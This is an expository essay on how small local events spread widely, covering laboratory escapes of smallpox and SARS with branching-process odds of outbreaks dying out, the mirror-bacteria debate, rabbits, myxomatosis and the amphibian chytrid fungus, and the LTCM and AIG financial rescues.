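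Smallpox does pass between people. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. The following year Janet Parker, a photographer at Birmingham University's medical school in England, caught the disease from virus that had escaped from a laboratory there. Mortimer (2018), who reviewed a book about the case, describes a small, underfunded research group in inadequate rooms. The group wanted to be able to identify any related virus that might appear once smallpox was gone, so this accident too came from work meant to protect people. Parker died on 11 September 1978. She had infected only her mother, who survived.

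Smallpox is deadly, but it is easier to stop than influenza because patients rarely infect others before they are visibly ill, and vaccination can protect people even in the first few days after exposure. The eradication campaign relied on both facts. *Smallpox* describes how health workers isolated each patient under a 24-hour guard, traced everyone the patient had met since falling ill, and vaccinated those people and all residents within five kilometres. Officials in Birmingham also isolated and vaccinated contacts, and had the advantage of starting from a single case.

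SARS, a severe lung disease caused by a coronavirus, first appeared in southern China in late 2002, and that outbreak did not come from a laboratory. It reached about thirty countries and territories, infected some 8,000 people and killed nearly 800. Health authorities ended the epidemic by July 2003 without a vaccine or an effective drug. Most patients passed the virus on only when they were clearly ill, often in hospital, and infections without symptoms were rare. Hospitals and officials could therefore stop most of the spread by isolating people with symptoms and monitoring their contacts. The related virus that causes COVID-19 often spreads from people who don't feel ill, which is a large part of why the same methods did not stop it.

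After the epidemic, SARS infected six people through laboratories in less than a year. The first was a student in Singapore who handled West Nile virus samples in August 2003 without knowing that they also contained SARS. Officials identified 84 contacts and quarantined 25, and none fell ill. In December a researcher in Taiwan handled a leaking waste bag without proper protection because he was in a hurry to travel. He then flew to a conference in Singapore. Officials quarantined 74 or 95 of his contacts, depending on the report, and none is known to have caught the disease.

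The other four infections came from one institute in Beijing in early 2004, and three of those people infected nobody. The fourth, a student who did not work with SARS, travelled home by train while ill and infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people. Officials quarantined at least 747 people, and the chain ended after eight cases. Two of the four institute infections had happened in February, before this outbreak began, but officials did not confirm them until May.

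In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus leaked from a damaged drain at Pirbright, an English site shared by a research institute and a vaccine manufacturer, and reached nearby farms. The authorities restricted the movement of livestock and culled 1,578 animals, but they lifted the restrictions too early and the disease returned in September. They eventually stopped it, at a cost of about £200 million.

### How often an escape dies out by itself

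The escapes in Singapore, Taiwan and Birmingham may have ended because public health services are good at containing them. But an outbreak that starts with one person can also end by luck, because that person may happen to infect nobody. The arithmetic shows how large a part luck can play.

Suppose the reproduction number, R, is 3, a common estimate for SARS before countermeasures, and nobody does anything to stop the disease. Let q be the chance that an outbreak started by one infected person eventually dies out. If that person infects two others, both of their outbreaks must die out, which has a chance of q × q. If the person infects three others, the chance is q × q × q, and so on. Averaging over the possible numbers of people infected gives an equation for q.

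If everyone is equally infectious, the number of people each patient infects varies only by chance, and the equation is

q = e^(−R(1 − q))

With R = 3, the answer is about 0.06. An escape would die out by itself about 6 per cent of the time.

Real patients differ enormously, however. James Lloyd-Smith and colleagues introduced a measure of this in 2005, the *dispersion parameter* k. The lower k is, the more uneven the spread. When k is small, it is also roughly the share of patients who cause 80 per cent of new infections. *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* gives an estimate of 0.16 for SARS, so about one patient in six was responsible for four-fifths of the spread. The equation becomes

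q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)^(−k)

With R = 3 and k = 0.16, q is about 0.76. Patients still infect three people on average, but 62 per cent infect nobody, compared with 5 per cent if everyone were equally infectious. If an escape starts with a random person, that person will therefore usually infect nobody.

The chance that several separate escapes all die out is q multiplied by itself once for each escape:

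| Separate escapes | All die out, equal infectiousness | All die out, SARS-like variation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 76% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 58% |
| 5 | less than one in a million | 26% |
| 10 | less than one in a billion | 7% |
| 20 | practically zero | 0.4% |

This is why a run of harmless escapes is weak evidence of good containment. If one country contains every escape and another does nothing, a single escape of a SARS-like virus will end harmlessly every time in the first and 76 per cent of the time in the second, so one harmless escape does little to distinguish them. About ten in a row provide as much evidence as one would if every infected person were equally infectious.

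Five of the six people who caught SARS in laboratories infected nobody else. Without any isolation or quarantine, there would still have been about a 27 per cent chance that at least five of the six infected nobody. The case for crediting the authorities is stronger for the Beijing outbreak, because the nurse had already infected five people. The chance that five separate chains of infection all die out without intervention is 26 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for one, so luck could still explain the end of that outbreak, but less easily.

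But when spread is uneven, the outbreaks that survive tend to begin with someone who infects many people at once, so they can be large before anyone notices them. *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* points out that large outbreaks can occur even when R is below 1. These outbreaks eventually die out, but only after many people have fallen ill.

These figures apply to a virus like SARS. With influenza, the number of people each case infects seems to vary less, so fewer escapes should die out by chance. If the 1977 virus came from a trial on several thousand recruits, it would have had almost no chance of dying out this way, because the researchers would have introduced it thousands of times at once.

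The published record is also biased toward escapes that spread. An infected technician who recovers at home and infects nobody may never be listed, and the two February cases in Beijing almost weren't. Counting all such cases would make escapes look more common but less dangerous. It would not show whether precautions were the reason the harmless ones did no harm.

### The origin of COVID-19

Scientists and governments still disagree about whether the COVID-19 pandemic began with an infected animal or a research accident. In its latest assessment, *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), the World Health Organization (WHO) advisory group on the question concluded that the weight of available evidence suggests the virus passed to people from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* reports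 that the group could not rule out an accidental laboratory-related event. According to WHO, China has not supplied hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about the work and safety conditions at Wuhan's laboratories. In a summary of their findings, 23 of the group's 27 original members wrote that without more data, nobody can be certain when, where or how the virus entered the human population. Whether the source was an animal or a research accident, the pandemic began with a small local event, such as an infection at a market or in a laboratory.

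### Mirror bacteria

Most older people could resist the 1977 virus. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against building *mirror bacteria*, which might meet very little resistance anywhere. Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove. All known life uses the same form of each, with proteins made of left-handed amino acids and DNA that contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each.

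Nobody has made a mirror bacterium. The fear is that immune systems, which recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, might not respond properly to one. Viruses and other natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. If it found enough food, it could then spread through people, animals and plants. The containment assumption would fail at its most basic level, because every country would lack the same biological defences.

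The case rests mostly on theory, because the scientists want to prevent the experiment that would settle it. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported that one scientist criticized the warning for not discussing in more depth how the immune system might respond and the many drugs that might work against such bacteria. Ruslan Medzhitov, a Yale immunologist who helped write the warning, replied in effect that the stakes justify agreement beforehand, because an accidental release could devastate the world.

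Scientists quickly agreed on the main point. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe, including several who had been trying to create mirror bacteria, now think that nobody should. Carnegie also notes that mirror bacteria seem to offer no substantial benefits. That makes them easier to give up than CFCs, which had an industry and millions of customers by the time anyone suspected a problem.

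In February 2025, nearly 100 experts signed a statement at a biotechnology conference named after Asilomar, the Californian site of a 1975 meeting on genetic engineering. They said nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Britain's main public research funder only added the subject to its guidance on research that others might misuse. In The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady said he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not immediately imposed a moratorium.

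Scientists have found it harder to agree on what to do about the earlier steps. Attendees at meetings in Paris and Manchester later in 2025 discussed how to govern research that stops short of a living mirror cell, ECOticias reported. Some of that research has medical uses, because mirror proteins can last longer in the body and may make good drugs. The statements so far are recommendations that a laboratory could ignore. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make mirror life was growing and that laboratories had already built several of its basic parts, according to BBC Science Focus.

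## Introduced rabbits, myxomatosis and the amphibian fungus

On Christmas Day 1859, the ship *Lightning* reached Melbourne with 24 rabbits for Thomas Austin, an English settler who wanted to hunt them on his estate, Barwon Park. Rabbits, like viruses, multiply without further help, and in 1865 Austin told a local newspaper that he had killed 20,000 of them there. Growth from 24 to 20,000 in six years would mean the population doubled every seven or eight months. The rabbits' descendants spread across Australia at about 100 kilometres a year. Within 50 years they occupied an area 13 times the size of the species' native range in Spain and Portugal, the fastest spread on record for an introduced mammal.

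Rabbits still cost Australian agriculture more than A$200 million a year and harm 322 threatened species, according to *The impact of integrating rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus (K5) release with pindone baiting on wild rabbit populations*.

### Why earlier rabbits had not spread

Five domestic rabbits arrived in Australia with the first British fleet in 1788, and records show more than 90 importations to the mainland before Austin's. In at least 30 per cent of these cases, the rabbits were reportedly released. Some formed colonies, but no colony spread far for seventy years.

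*A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) compared the genes of 187 rabbits, including 62 from the Australian mainland. Of those 62, 57 belonged to one closely related group, although they came from places thousands of kilometres apart. If many of the old colonies had expanded, rabbits in different regions would have had different ancestors. The other five came from the Sydney area. Four were mostly of domestic descent, and one resembled wild British rabbits.

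Two other findings connect the large group with Austin. Its genetic diversity falls with distance from Barwon Park, as usually happens when a few animals at the edge of an expanding population start each new colony. Its rare gene variants also occur most often in rabbits from south-west England, where Austin's family caught the animals they sent him. An earlier genetic study concluded that the invasion had several origins, but it included no European or domestic rabbits for comparison.

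According to a relative of Austin's, wild rabbits were so scarce around their village that the family could find only six, all half-grown and taken from nests. They completed the shipment with seven grey rabbits that villagers had kept in hutches. Thirteen rabbits left England and 24 arrived, so they had probably bred during the 80-day voyage. Earlier imports seem to have been almost entirely domestic, and contemporaries described tame rabbits with floppy ears and fancy coats. Alves and colleagues think Austin's rabbits succeeded because their wild ancestry suited them to life outdoors.

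Settlers had also been making the country more suitable for rabbits by clearing land for pasture and killing predators. Alves and colleagues argue that these changes alone did not set off the invasion, because several colonies should then have expanded and only one did. They also note that rabbits had lived in Tasmania and New Zealand for decades before becoming pests there in the 1860s, when animals with wild ancestry arrived.

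This is good evidence that one introduction was responsible for most of the invasion, but weaker evidence that wild genes were the reason. Austin's rabbits might have spread because they started in good pasture at the right time and occupied the land before any rivals. The rabbit of wild British descent found near Sydney came from a population that never spread, possibly because Austin's rabbits had already taken the surrounding country. Wild genes and good circumstances probably both mattered, since wild rabbits also depend on pasture.

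### A virus released on one estate

After long fences failed to keep rabbits out, Australian scientists eventually turned to another imported organism, the myxoma virus. It causes only a mild disease in its natural hosts, American rabbits, but the strain Australia used killed more than 99 per cent of European rabbits in tests. Field trials before the Second World War were disappointing because they took place in dry country without mosquitoes, which carry the virus between rabbits. In December 1950, after widespread flooding, the virus spread from new trial sites in the Murray Valley across much of south-eastern Australia. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* reports a rough contemporary estimate that it killed tens of millions of rabbits.

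Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, a retired French doctor and bacteriologist, read about this success. He had too many rabbits on his estate at Maillebois, west of Paris. In June 1952 he obtained the virus from a laboratory in Lausanne, injected two wild rabbits and released them. He thought the disease would stay on the estate because the grounds were enclosed. Within six weeks about 98 per cent of his rabbits were dead.

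Mosquitoes and fleas could carry the disease off the estate even if the rabbits were confined there. In early October, two French researchers, Jacotot and Vallée, heard that wild rabbits around Rambouillet were dying in large numbers. The disease reached nine French departments that year and most others in 1953. By August it had reached the Channel coast, and in September people noticed sick rabbits at Bough Beech, a village in Kent.

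How the virus crossed the sea is still uncertain. Sellers (1987), in *Possible windborne spread of myxomatosis to England in 1953*, found from weather records that a warm south-easterly wind on the night of 11–12 August could have carried infected mosquitoes from France to Bough Beech in about seven or eight hours, though this doesn't show that it did. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* treats the introduction to Britain as clearly deliberate, and the historian Bartrip (2008), in *Myxomatosis*, names an individual who may have brought the disease from France. But if the wind could carry the virus, as Sellers suggests, preventing people from smuggling it in would only have delayed its arrival.

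Armand-Delille acted alone and needed only two rabbits and a laboratory sample. He also assumed that a boundary would contain the disease, without testing whether the insects that carry it could cross.

Other people then helped the virus spread. Some European countries tried hard to stop it and failed, but many farmers were delighted to be rid of their rabbits. According to *Myxomatosis in 1950s Britain*, the British government let the outbreak run its course and later adopted a policy of exterminating rabbits. A French court fined Armand-Delille 5,000 francs in 1955. The following year, a former head of the French forestry service gave him a gold medal with his portrait on one side and a dead rabbit on the other.

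### The effects on rabbits, predators and a butterfly

Britain lost about 99 per cent of its wild rabbits, and France lost an estimated 90 to 95 per cent. British farmers benefited. Rabbits had been causing around £50 million of damage a year, and with most of them gone, grassland and cereal production increased.

The effects on other wildlife were mixed. Sumption and Flowerdew (1985), in *The ecological effects of the decline in Rabbits (Oryctolagus cuniculus L.) due to myxomatosis*, report that buzzards and stoats declined for lack of prey and recovered only slowly. Foxes, polecats and kestrels increased, partly because voles flourished in the longer grass and partly because people set fewer rabbit traps, which had also been catching predators. The Iberian lynx had no such alternative prey because it eats little besides rabbits.

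Myxomatosis also harmed the large blue butterfly, an effect that anyone deciding whether to release a rabbit disease in 1952 would probably not have considered. The butterfly's caterpillars grow up in the nests of certain ants, and those ants declined when rabbits stopped keeping the grass short. The species became extinct in Britain in 1979.

### How rabbits and the virus adapted

Rabbits recovered partly because the virus became less deadly. A rabbit infected with Armand-Delille's strain becomes infectious on about the fifth day and dies on about the thirteenth, so insects have roughly eight days to pick up the virus. Rabbits infected with some milder strains live for about 23 days, which gives insects about 18 days if the rabbits become infectious at the same point. The mildest strains spread poorly because the rabbit's immune system soon suppresses them. Strains of intermediate severity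 therefore became the most common in both Australia and Britain, although many of them still killed most of the rabbits they infected.

The rabbits also became more resistant, because the survivors were the ones that bred. At Lake Urana in New South Wales, researchers caught rabbits that had not yet had the disease and infected them with a standard strain. Over seven annual outbreaks, the share that died fell from 90 to 26 per cent. Resistance appeared more slowly in Britain. It was still slight in 1966, but ten years later nearly 80 per cent of rabbits from the same British site survived a similar test.

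Evolution curbed myxomatosis, which no government had managed to do, but this took decades and tens of millions of rabbits died. The virus also kept evolving. By 1981 more than a third of British virus samples were in the second most lethal of the standard classes, possibly because only a harsher virus could still spread well among resistant rabbits. In 2018 a form adapted to hares appeared in Spain and caused a marked decline in the Iberian hare, according to *Outbreak of an Emerging Recombinant of Myxoma Virus ha‐MYXV in European Brown Hares*.

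### A fungus in the amphibian trade

Of the three introductions in this section, only the amphibian fungus has spread nearly worldwide. Austin's rabbits overran one continent and contributed to the rabbit populations of two nearby island groups, while Armand-Delille's virus spread through western Europe. The fungus, *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* (Bd), lives on every continent except Antarctica, which has no amphibians. *Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus* reports that researchers have found it in 93 of the 134 countries where they looked and in 1,375 of the 2,525 amphibian species they sampled.

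Bd belongs to the chytrids, a group of fungi, many of which live in water. It infects the skin, which amphibians use to take in water and salts. A severe infection, called chytridiomycosis, can kill them. Some amphibian species carry the fungus without much harm, which makes them good at spreading it.

O'Hanlon and colleagues (2018), in *Recent Asian origin of chytrid fungi causing global amphibian declines*, compared the genes of Bd from different parts of the world and traced it to the Korean peninsula, where one lineage looks like the ancestral population of the others. They dated the emergence of the deadly fungus to the early twentieth century, when commercial trade in live amphibians was growing worldwide. The North American bullfrog, the most intensively farmed frog in the world, seems to have been an especially important carrier, according to *Chytridiomycosis Outbreak in a Chilean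 Giant Frog (Calyptocephalella gayi) Captive Breeding Program*.

Herpetologists noticed puzzling declines in amphibians in the 1970s, but scientists took about two more decades to recognise that the problem was global. They first described the disease in 1998, and the fungus may have been spreading for most of a century before anyone knew it existed. Myxomatosis was noticed much sooner, since Armand-Delille's neighbours were finding dead rabbits within months.

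The small actor is also hardest to identify in the case of the fungus. One infected shipment may have been enough to start the spread, but nobody knows whose it was. O'Hanlon and colleagues found that the fungus is still moving between continents, so many traders could have caused the damage over many years. None of them would have had reason to suspect that a healthy-looking frog was dangerous. The case is strong evidence that a small local organism can reach most of the world, but much weaker evidence that one person can be responsible for the damage.

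### The dispute over 501 species

Ben Scheele and colleagues estimated in 2019 that chytridiomycosis had contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, including 90 that they presumed extinct. These estimates cover both Bd and a related fungus that attacks salamanders. Many later papers repeat them as settled facts.

Lambert, Womack and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on “Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity”*, objected that other scientists could not reproduce how the estimate graded its evidence. In 21 cases the only reference was a survey of expert opinion. Lambert and colleagues agreed that amphibian diseases deserve attention, but said it was still an open question which species the fungus has affected, and how many.

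*Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species* (Heard, Smith and Ripp, 2011) reviewed the amphibian species that the Red List, the main international register of threatened species, described as at risk from chytridiomycosis, the disease the fungus causes. Researchers had confirmed that the fungus was making animals ill in only 14 per cent of these species. For the rest, assessors had listed the disease as a threat as a precaution.

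Scheele and colleagues replied that their critics had taken too narrow a view of the evidence, and reaffirmed that the disease had "unambiguous" effects on at least 501 species. There is good reason to look beyond direct tests. Many populations collapsed before the disease was described in 1998, so counting only confirmed cases would leave out many real victims. But experts relying on their judgement can also blame the fungus for losses that had other causes, such as the destruction of forests and wetlands. Both "unambiguous" and "at least" are therefore too strong for the total, which is best treated as an informed estimate that could be too high or too low. If half of the attributions were mistaken, about 250 species would remain, still an extraordinary toll for one disease.

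### How often introductions spread

Biologists have often used the *tens rule* to estimate how frequently introduced species do harm. Under this rule, about one in ten introduced species establishes a lasting population and about one in ten of those becomes invasive, or about one in a hundred overall. Some researchers use "invasive" to mean that a species spreads widely, and others to mean that it does damage.

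The tens rule fits some groups badly. *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America* (Jeschke and Strayer, 2005) found a success rate of about 50 per cent at each step, so about one introduced vertebrate in four went on to spread. *Global assessment of establishment success for amphibian and reptile invaders* (Ferreira, Callahan and colleagues, 2012) collected 206 successful and 165 failed introductions of amphibians, a success rate of 56 per cent at the first step. *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (NE CASC, 2024) reports that Will Pfadenhauer and Bethany Bradley also found higher rates of invasion among plants than the rule predicts.

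These higher figures are probably somewhat inflated because, as with laboratory escapes, many failures go unrecorded. The true rate for vertebrates may be well below one in four, but it would be as low as one in a hundred only if a great many failures had gone unrecorded.

Even a low rate becomes dangerous when people keep trying. If each introduced species has a chance p of spreading, the chance that at least one of n species does so is

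1 − (1 − p)^n

| Species introduced | At least one spreads, if p = 1% | At least one spreads, if p = 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 25% |
| 10 | 10% | 94% |
| 90 | 60% | almost certain |
| 300 | 95% | almost certain |

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is not true of repeated introductions of one species. Larger groups are more likely to establish themselves, because a handful of animals can easily die out by chance. Birds rarely establish themselves from fewer than five individuals, and *Successful population establishment from small introductions appears to be less common than believed* casts doubt on the supposed exceptions. Rabbits may need fewer. A sixteenth-century Portuguese historian blamed a single pregnant doe for an infestation that drove the settlers off Porto Santo, near Madeira.

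Repetition also gives people more chances to change something important. If the early Australian rabbits failed because they were tame, a hundred more tame rabbits might have failed as well, and the long record of harmless releases was poor evidence of what a few wild ones would do. Similarly, earlier attempts to introduce the myxoma virus in Europe had failed, and the unsuccessful Australian trials had tested it in places without mosquitoes. In each case, the evidence of safety came from conditions that later changed.

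*Invasive Alien Species Pose Major Global Threats to Nature, Economies, Food Security*, published in 2023 by IPBES, the body that assesses biodiversity research for governments, reports that people have introduced more than 37,000 alien species to new regions. More than 3,500 of these, about 9 per cent, are harmful. Invasive species have played a key part in 60 per cent of the world's plant and animal extinctions, though often alongside other causes.

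IPBES estimates that biological invasions cost more than $423 billion a year, and reports that this cost has quadrupled every decade since 1970. That growth implies a total of roughly $3 trillion over the period. Alves and colleagues cite an estimate of $1.3 trillion for the past 50 years, less than half as much, so the cost figures are very approximate. They also combine thousands of separate invasions, most of them far smaller than the spread of the amphibian fungus.

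### Eradication on islands and continents

To eradicate an invasive animal, people have to kill the last survivors and prevent new ones from arriving. Both are easier on a small island, where hunters can search all the land and the sea helps keep new animals out.

A virus helped eradicate the cats on Marion Island, in the southern Indian Ocean. People brought cats there in 1949 to catch mice at a weather station, and by 1975 there were more than 2,000 of them, eating seabirds. A cat virus released in 1977 killed most of them, cutting the number to about 600 within five years. People still had to trap and hunt the rest, and the island has had no cats since 1991, according to *Exploring Host–Pathogen Interactions through Biological Control*. The whole campaign took about 14 years.

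On a continent, the survivors have too many places to hide, and animals from neighbouring districts move into any area that people clear. If 99 per cent of a population were killed and the rest doubled every seven or eight months, as Austin's rabbits may have done, the population would be back to its old size in about four years. Australia's rabbits recovered much more slowly because myxomatosis kept returning. In the early 1990s, rabbit numbers were still only about 5 per cent of their pre-1950 level in farming areas, and 25 per cent in the drier rangelands. That is a great success for pest control, but it depends on a disease that keeps killing rabbits without eradicating them.

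The sea is also a less reliable barrier than it was in 1859. A second rabbit disease, the haemorrhagic virus RHDV2, appeared in Australia in a form very similar to one from Portugal. *Domestic European Rabbits Oryctolagus cuniculus* suggests that it may have arrived on an air passenger's clothes or shoes. The virus then reached New Zealand by a separate route.

Nobody has a realistic way to remove Bd from the world's ponds and streams, so the remaining options are to protect particular species and to stop new strains from travelling. Stopping new strains is still worthwhile even though the fungus is already widespread. Karen Lips, an amphibian ecologist quoted in The Scientist's *Origin of Frog-Killing Chytrid Fungus Found*, accepted that one horse had already bolted but added that "there are other horses in the barn". O'Hanlon and colleagues found every known lineage in traded species, along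 with three hybrids, which suggests that strains can exchange genes when trade brings them together.

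## Financial contagion from Long-Term Capital Management and AIG

Barings failed in 1995 without bringing down another bank. Three years later Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), an American investment fund with fewer than 200 employees, came so close to failing that fourteen banks and brokers paid about $3.6 billion to keep it going. In 2008 the insurer American International Group (AIG) needed far more than private firms would lend, partly because of contracts that a unit of about 400 people had sold. The US government committed up to about $182 billion to prevent its collapse. Debt spread the damage, as it had at Barings, but LTCM and AIG owed money to many of the world's largest banks.

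### How LTCM borrowed so much

LTCM was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated pool of money from wealthy people and institutions. Its founder was John Meriwether, a former vice chairman of the Wall Street firm Salomon Brothers, and his partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who won the 1997 Nobel Prize in economics. *When Genius Failed* (Lowenstein, 2000) puts the staff at "not quite two hundred people". CNNfn's *LTCM seeks financing* (1998) reported that 33 layoffs after the rescue removed a fifth of the workforce, which implies about 165 employees before the layoffs.

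*How Salesmanship and Brainpower Failed to Save Long-Term Capital* (Siconolfi, Raghavan and Pacelle, 1998) describes one of LTCM's early trades. In 1994, American government bonds with 29½ years left to run were slightly cheaper than almost identical 30-year bonds. LTCM bought $2 billion of the cheaper bonds, and borrowed and sold $2 billion of the 30-year bonds, planning to buy them back later. Six months later, the prices had moved closer together and LTCM had made $25 million. It had put up only $12 million of its own money, so it had tripled its stake. If the gap had instead widened by 0.6 per cent of the bonds' value, LTCM would have lost the whole $12 million.

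The fund made thousands of trades like this. It began 1998 with $4.8 billion of capital, just after returning $2.7 billion to investors without reducing its bets. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1999) reports that the fund held more than $125 billion in assets by the end of August. It also had derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, with a face value of more than $1.4 trillion. The two sides use the face value to calculate their payments, so it is far more than the fund could have lost.

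On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors around the world sold anything risky and bought the safest bonds they could find. LTCM had spread its money over many countries and markets, but most of its trades were versions of the same bet, that unusual price gaps would narrow. The gaps widened almost everywhere at once. The fund lost half a billion dollars on 21 August and $1.8 billion over the month, leaving $2.3 billion of capital to support $125 billion of assets. A further loss of less than 2 per cent of those assets would have wiped out the remaining capital.

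None of LTCM's creditors had stopped it from borrowing. About 75 firms lent to LTCM against bonds and about 50 traded private derivatives with it, and each saw mainly its own dealings with the fund. The Working Group found that they asked few questions because LTCM's partners were famous and the business was profitable.

### The private rescue

On 18 September, LTCM's partners contacted the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the branch of the US central bank that deals with Wall Street. Officials there had been following the fund's troubles but had not known how large its positions were. They feared a *fire sale*, in which creditors of a failed firm all seize and sell its assets at once. This lowers the price of similar assets held by other firms, including those that never lent to the failed firm, and some of them may have to sell too.

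LTCM estimated that its 17 largest trading partners would lose a total of $3 billion to $5 billion if it defaulted. Some expected to lose $300 million to $500 million each. Fleming and Liu, in *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*, describe how the New York Fed brought the main creditors together on 22 September. They broke off talks the next morning because a group led by Warren Buffett had offered to buy out the partners and put in $3.75 billion. That offer lapsed at 12.30, reportedly over legal problems. By about six in the evening, fourteen firms had agreed to invest $3.625 billion in exchange for 90 per cent of the fund, while two others at the talks had refused.

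The Fed lent no money. The new owners gradually sold most of the fund's positions and had their money back by the end of 1999. LTCM's original investors fared much worse. The US General Accounting Office reported in *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) that the fund had lost more than 90 per cent of its capital.

It is hard to know how much damage the rescue prevented. A loss of $500 million would have hurt a large Wall Street bank without ruining it, so the case for intervening rested on the risk of a fire sale, which never took place. The Working Group had some reason to fear one, because most large trading firms had already lost money that summer and markets had few buyers. But the creditors could still afford to fund a rescue, and they were few enough to negotiate in one building.

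### AIG's default swaps

AIG was much larger than LTCM, with more than $1 trillion in assets and 76 million customers. Its AIG Financial Products unit had only 400 employees and its main offices in London, according to Credit Writedowns' *AIG’s Cassano* (2010). The unit sold *credit default swaps*, which work much like insurance on a loan. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller promises to cover the loss if the borrower defaults. But American law didn't treat the swaps as insurance, and Insurance Journal (2011) reported that deregulation had barred state insurance regulators from supervising them.

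By 2007 the unit had sold this protection on $527 billion of debt. In September 2008, the swaps that ruined it covered only about $72 billion of securities backed by pools of loans, including subprime mortgages. AIG had to pay only after other investors had absorbed the first losses on each pool, so its managers thought the risk was close to zero. In August 2007 Joseph Cassano, who ran the unit, told investors he could not imagine a realistic scenario "that would see us losing $1 in any of those transactions".

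Cassano was thinking about defaults, but many of the contracts also allowed *collateral calls*. If the insured securities fell in price, or if a rating agency judged AIG less creditworthy, the buyer could demand a cash deposit as a guarantee that AIG could pay later. In the simplest version of the contract, a bank that had insured $100 million of securities could ask AIG for $30 million immediately if their market price fell to $70 million, even if every homeowner in the pool was still paying. AIG would get the money back if the price recovered, but it had to find the cash in the meantime.

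According to *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (Congressional Oversight Panel, 2010), AIG had posted about $13 billion in collateral by June 2008 and $32 billion by the end of September. It did not make its first payment for an actual default, of $15 million, until the last quarter of that year. Each round of collateral calls made AIG look weaker, which led to lower credit ratings and therefore more calls. Of the roughly 44,000 contracts held by AIG's Financial Products unit, 125 accounted for most of the unit's losses.

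The 400-person unit was only partly responsible for AIG's ruin, because another part of the company made an equally large mistake. That part lent out bonds belonging to AIG's life insurers and took cash as security, which the borrowers could demand back at short notice. Companies usually keep such cash in very safe investments, but from late 2005 AIG put much of it into mortgage securities, which by 2007 made up 60 per cent of a $76 billion pool. When the swaps made the borrowers nervous, they asked for their cash back, and AIG could not raise it by selling the mortgage securities because nobody wanted them.

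### Where the public money went

The New York Fed left JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs to organise a private loan for AIG. They failed, and on 16 September 2008, about a day after the attempt began, the Fed offered AIG $85 billion itself. Several more packages followed. The Oversight Panel traced much of the money:

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Banks that had borrowed AIG's bonds | $43.7 billion |
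| Banks with swaps on pooled mortgage securities | $27.1 billion for the securities, plus collateral |
| AIG's own insurance companies | $20.9 billion |
| People and firms that had lent to the Financial Products unit | $12.5 billion |
| American states and cities with money on deposit there | $12.1 billion |

The rows overlap because AIG's insurance subsidiaries needed new capital partly to repay the banks that had borrowed their bonds. The Panel gives both $16.5 billion and $22.5 billion for the collateral that the rescue financed. Barclays received $7 billion for returning bonds, Deutsche Bank $6.4 billion and Goldman Sachs $4.8 billion. California got back about $1 billion that it had raised for public projects and placed with AIG until it was needed. Some European banks received no cash but kept the AIG swaps they had bought so that regulators would let them hold less capital. Without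 the swaps, they would have needed about $16 billion more capital during the panic.

The U.S. Treasury puts its own share of the $182 billion for AIG at nearly $70 billion and the New York Fed's at $112 billion. It says the two had made a combined positive return of $22.7 billion by the time it sold its last AIG shares in December 2012. That return doesn't mean the risk was small, since as late as 2010 the Congressional Budget Office expected taxpayers to lose $36 billion.

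The Panel strongly criticised the decision to pay every creditor in full. It thought officials should have started earlier, pressed more banks to contribute and asked creditors to accept less than AIG owed them. Timothy Geithner, then head of the New York Fed, replied that only full payment would have stopped the panic. The Panel was right that officials had neglected AIG while they tried to save Lehman Brothers, an investment bank that went bankrupt on 15 September. But by then a rescue like LTCM's was probably no longer possible. The fourteen firms had paid an average of about $260 million each in 1998. The same number of firms would have had to pay about $6 billion each to provide $85 billion, and the most likely contributors were losing money on the same kind of mortgages. Citigroup and Merrill Lynch had reported losses of about $18 billion and $17 billion on them for 2007 alone.

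### How ten banks share a loss

When each bank lends to more of the others, a failure hurts more banks, but each of them loses less. *Financial Contagion* (Allen and Gale, 2000) uses a model of four regions to show that a system in which every bank has claims on every other can survive a shock that would bring down a chain of banks. *Contagion in Financial Networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2010) studies much larger networks with random links and finds that more links can make contagion less likely but more widespread when it does happen. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) proves that dense links make a system safer against small shocks, but that a system of groups with only weak links between them withstands large shocks better.

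A simple example with ten banks gives the same result. Each bank has capital of 10 and fails if it loses more than that. One bank fails and leaves a loss for its creditors. Any creditor that fails as a result passes the loss above its capital to its own creditors.

Suppose ten banks each have capital of 10, and one fails, leaving its creditors with a loss of 45. If it owes the other nine equally, each loses 5 and none fails. If the banks form a ring, in which each owes money only to the next, the first creditor takes the whole 45. It absorbs 10 and passes on 35, and the next three pass on 25, 15 and 5. Those four banks fail, and the fifth survives with half its capital. If the banks form two separate groups of five, the four others in the failed bank's group lose 11.25 each and fail, while the other group loses nothing.

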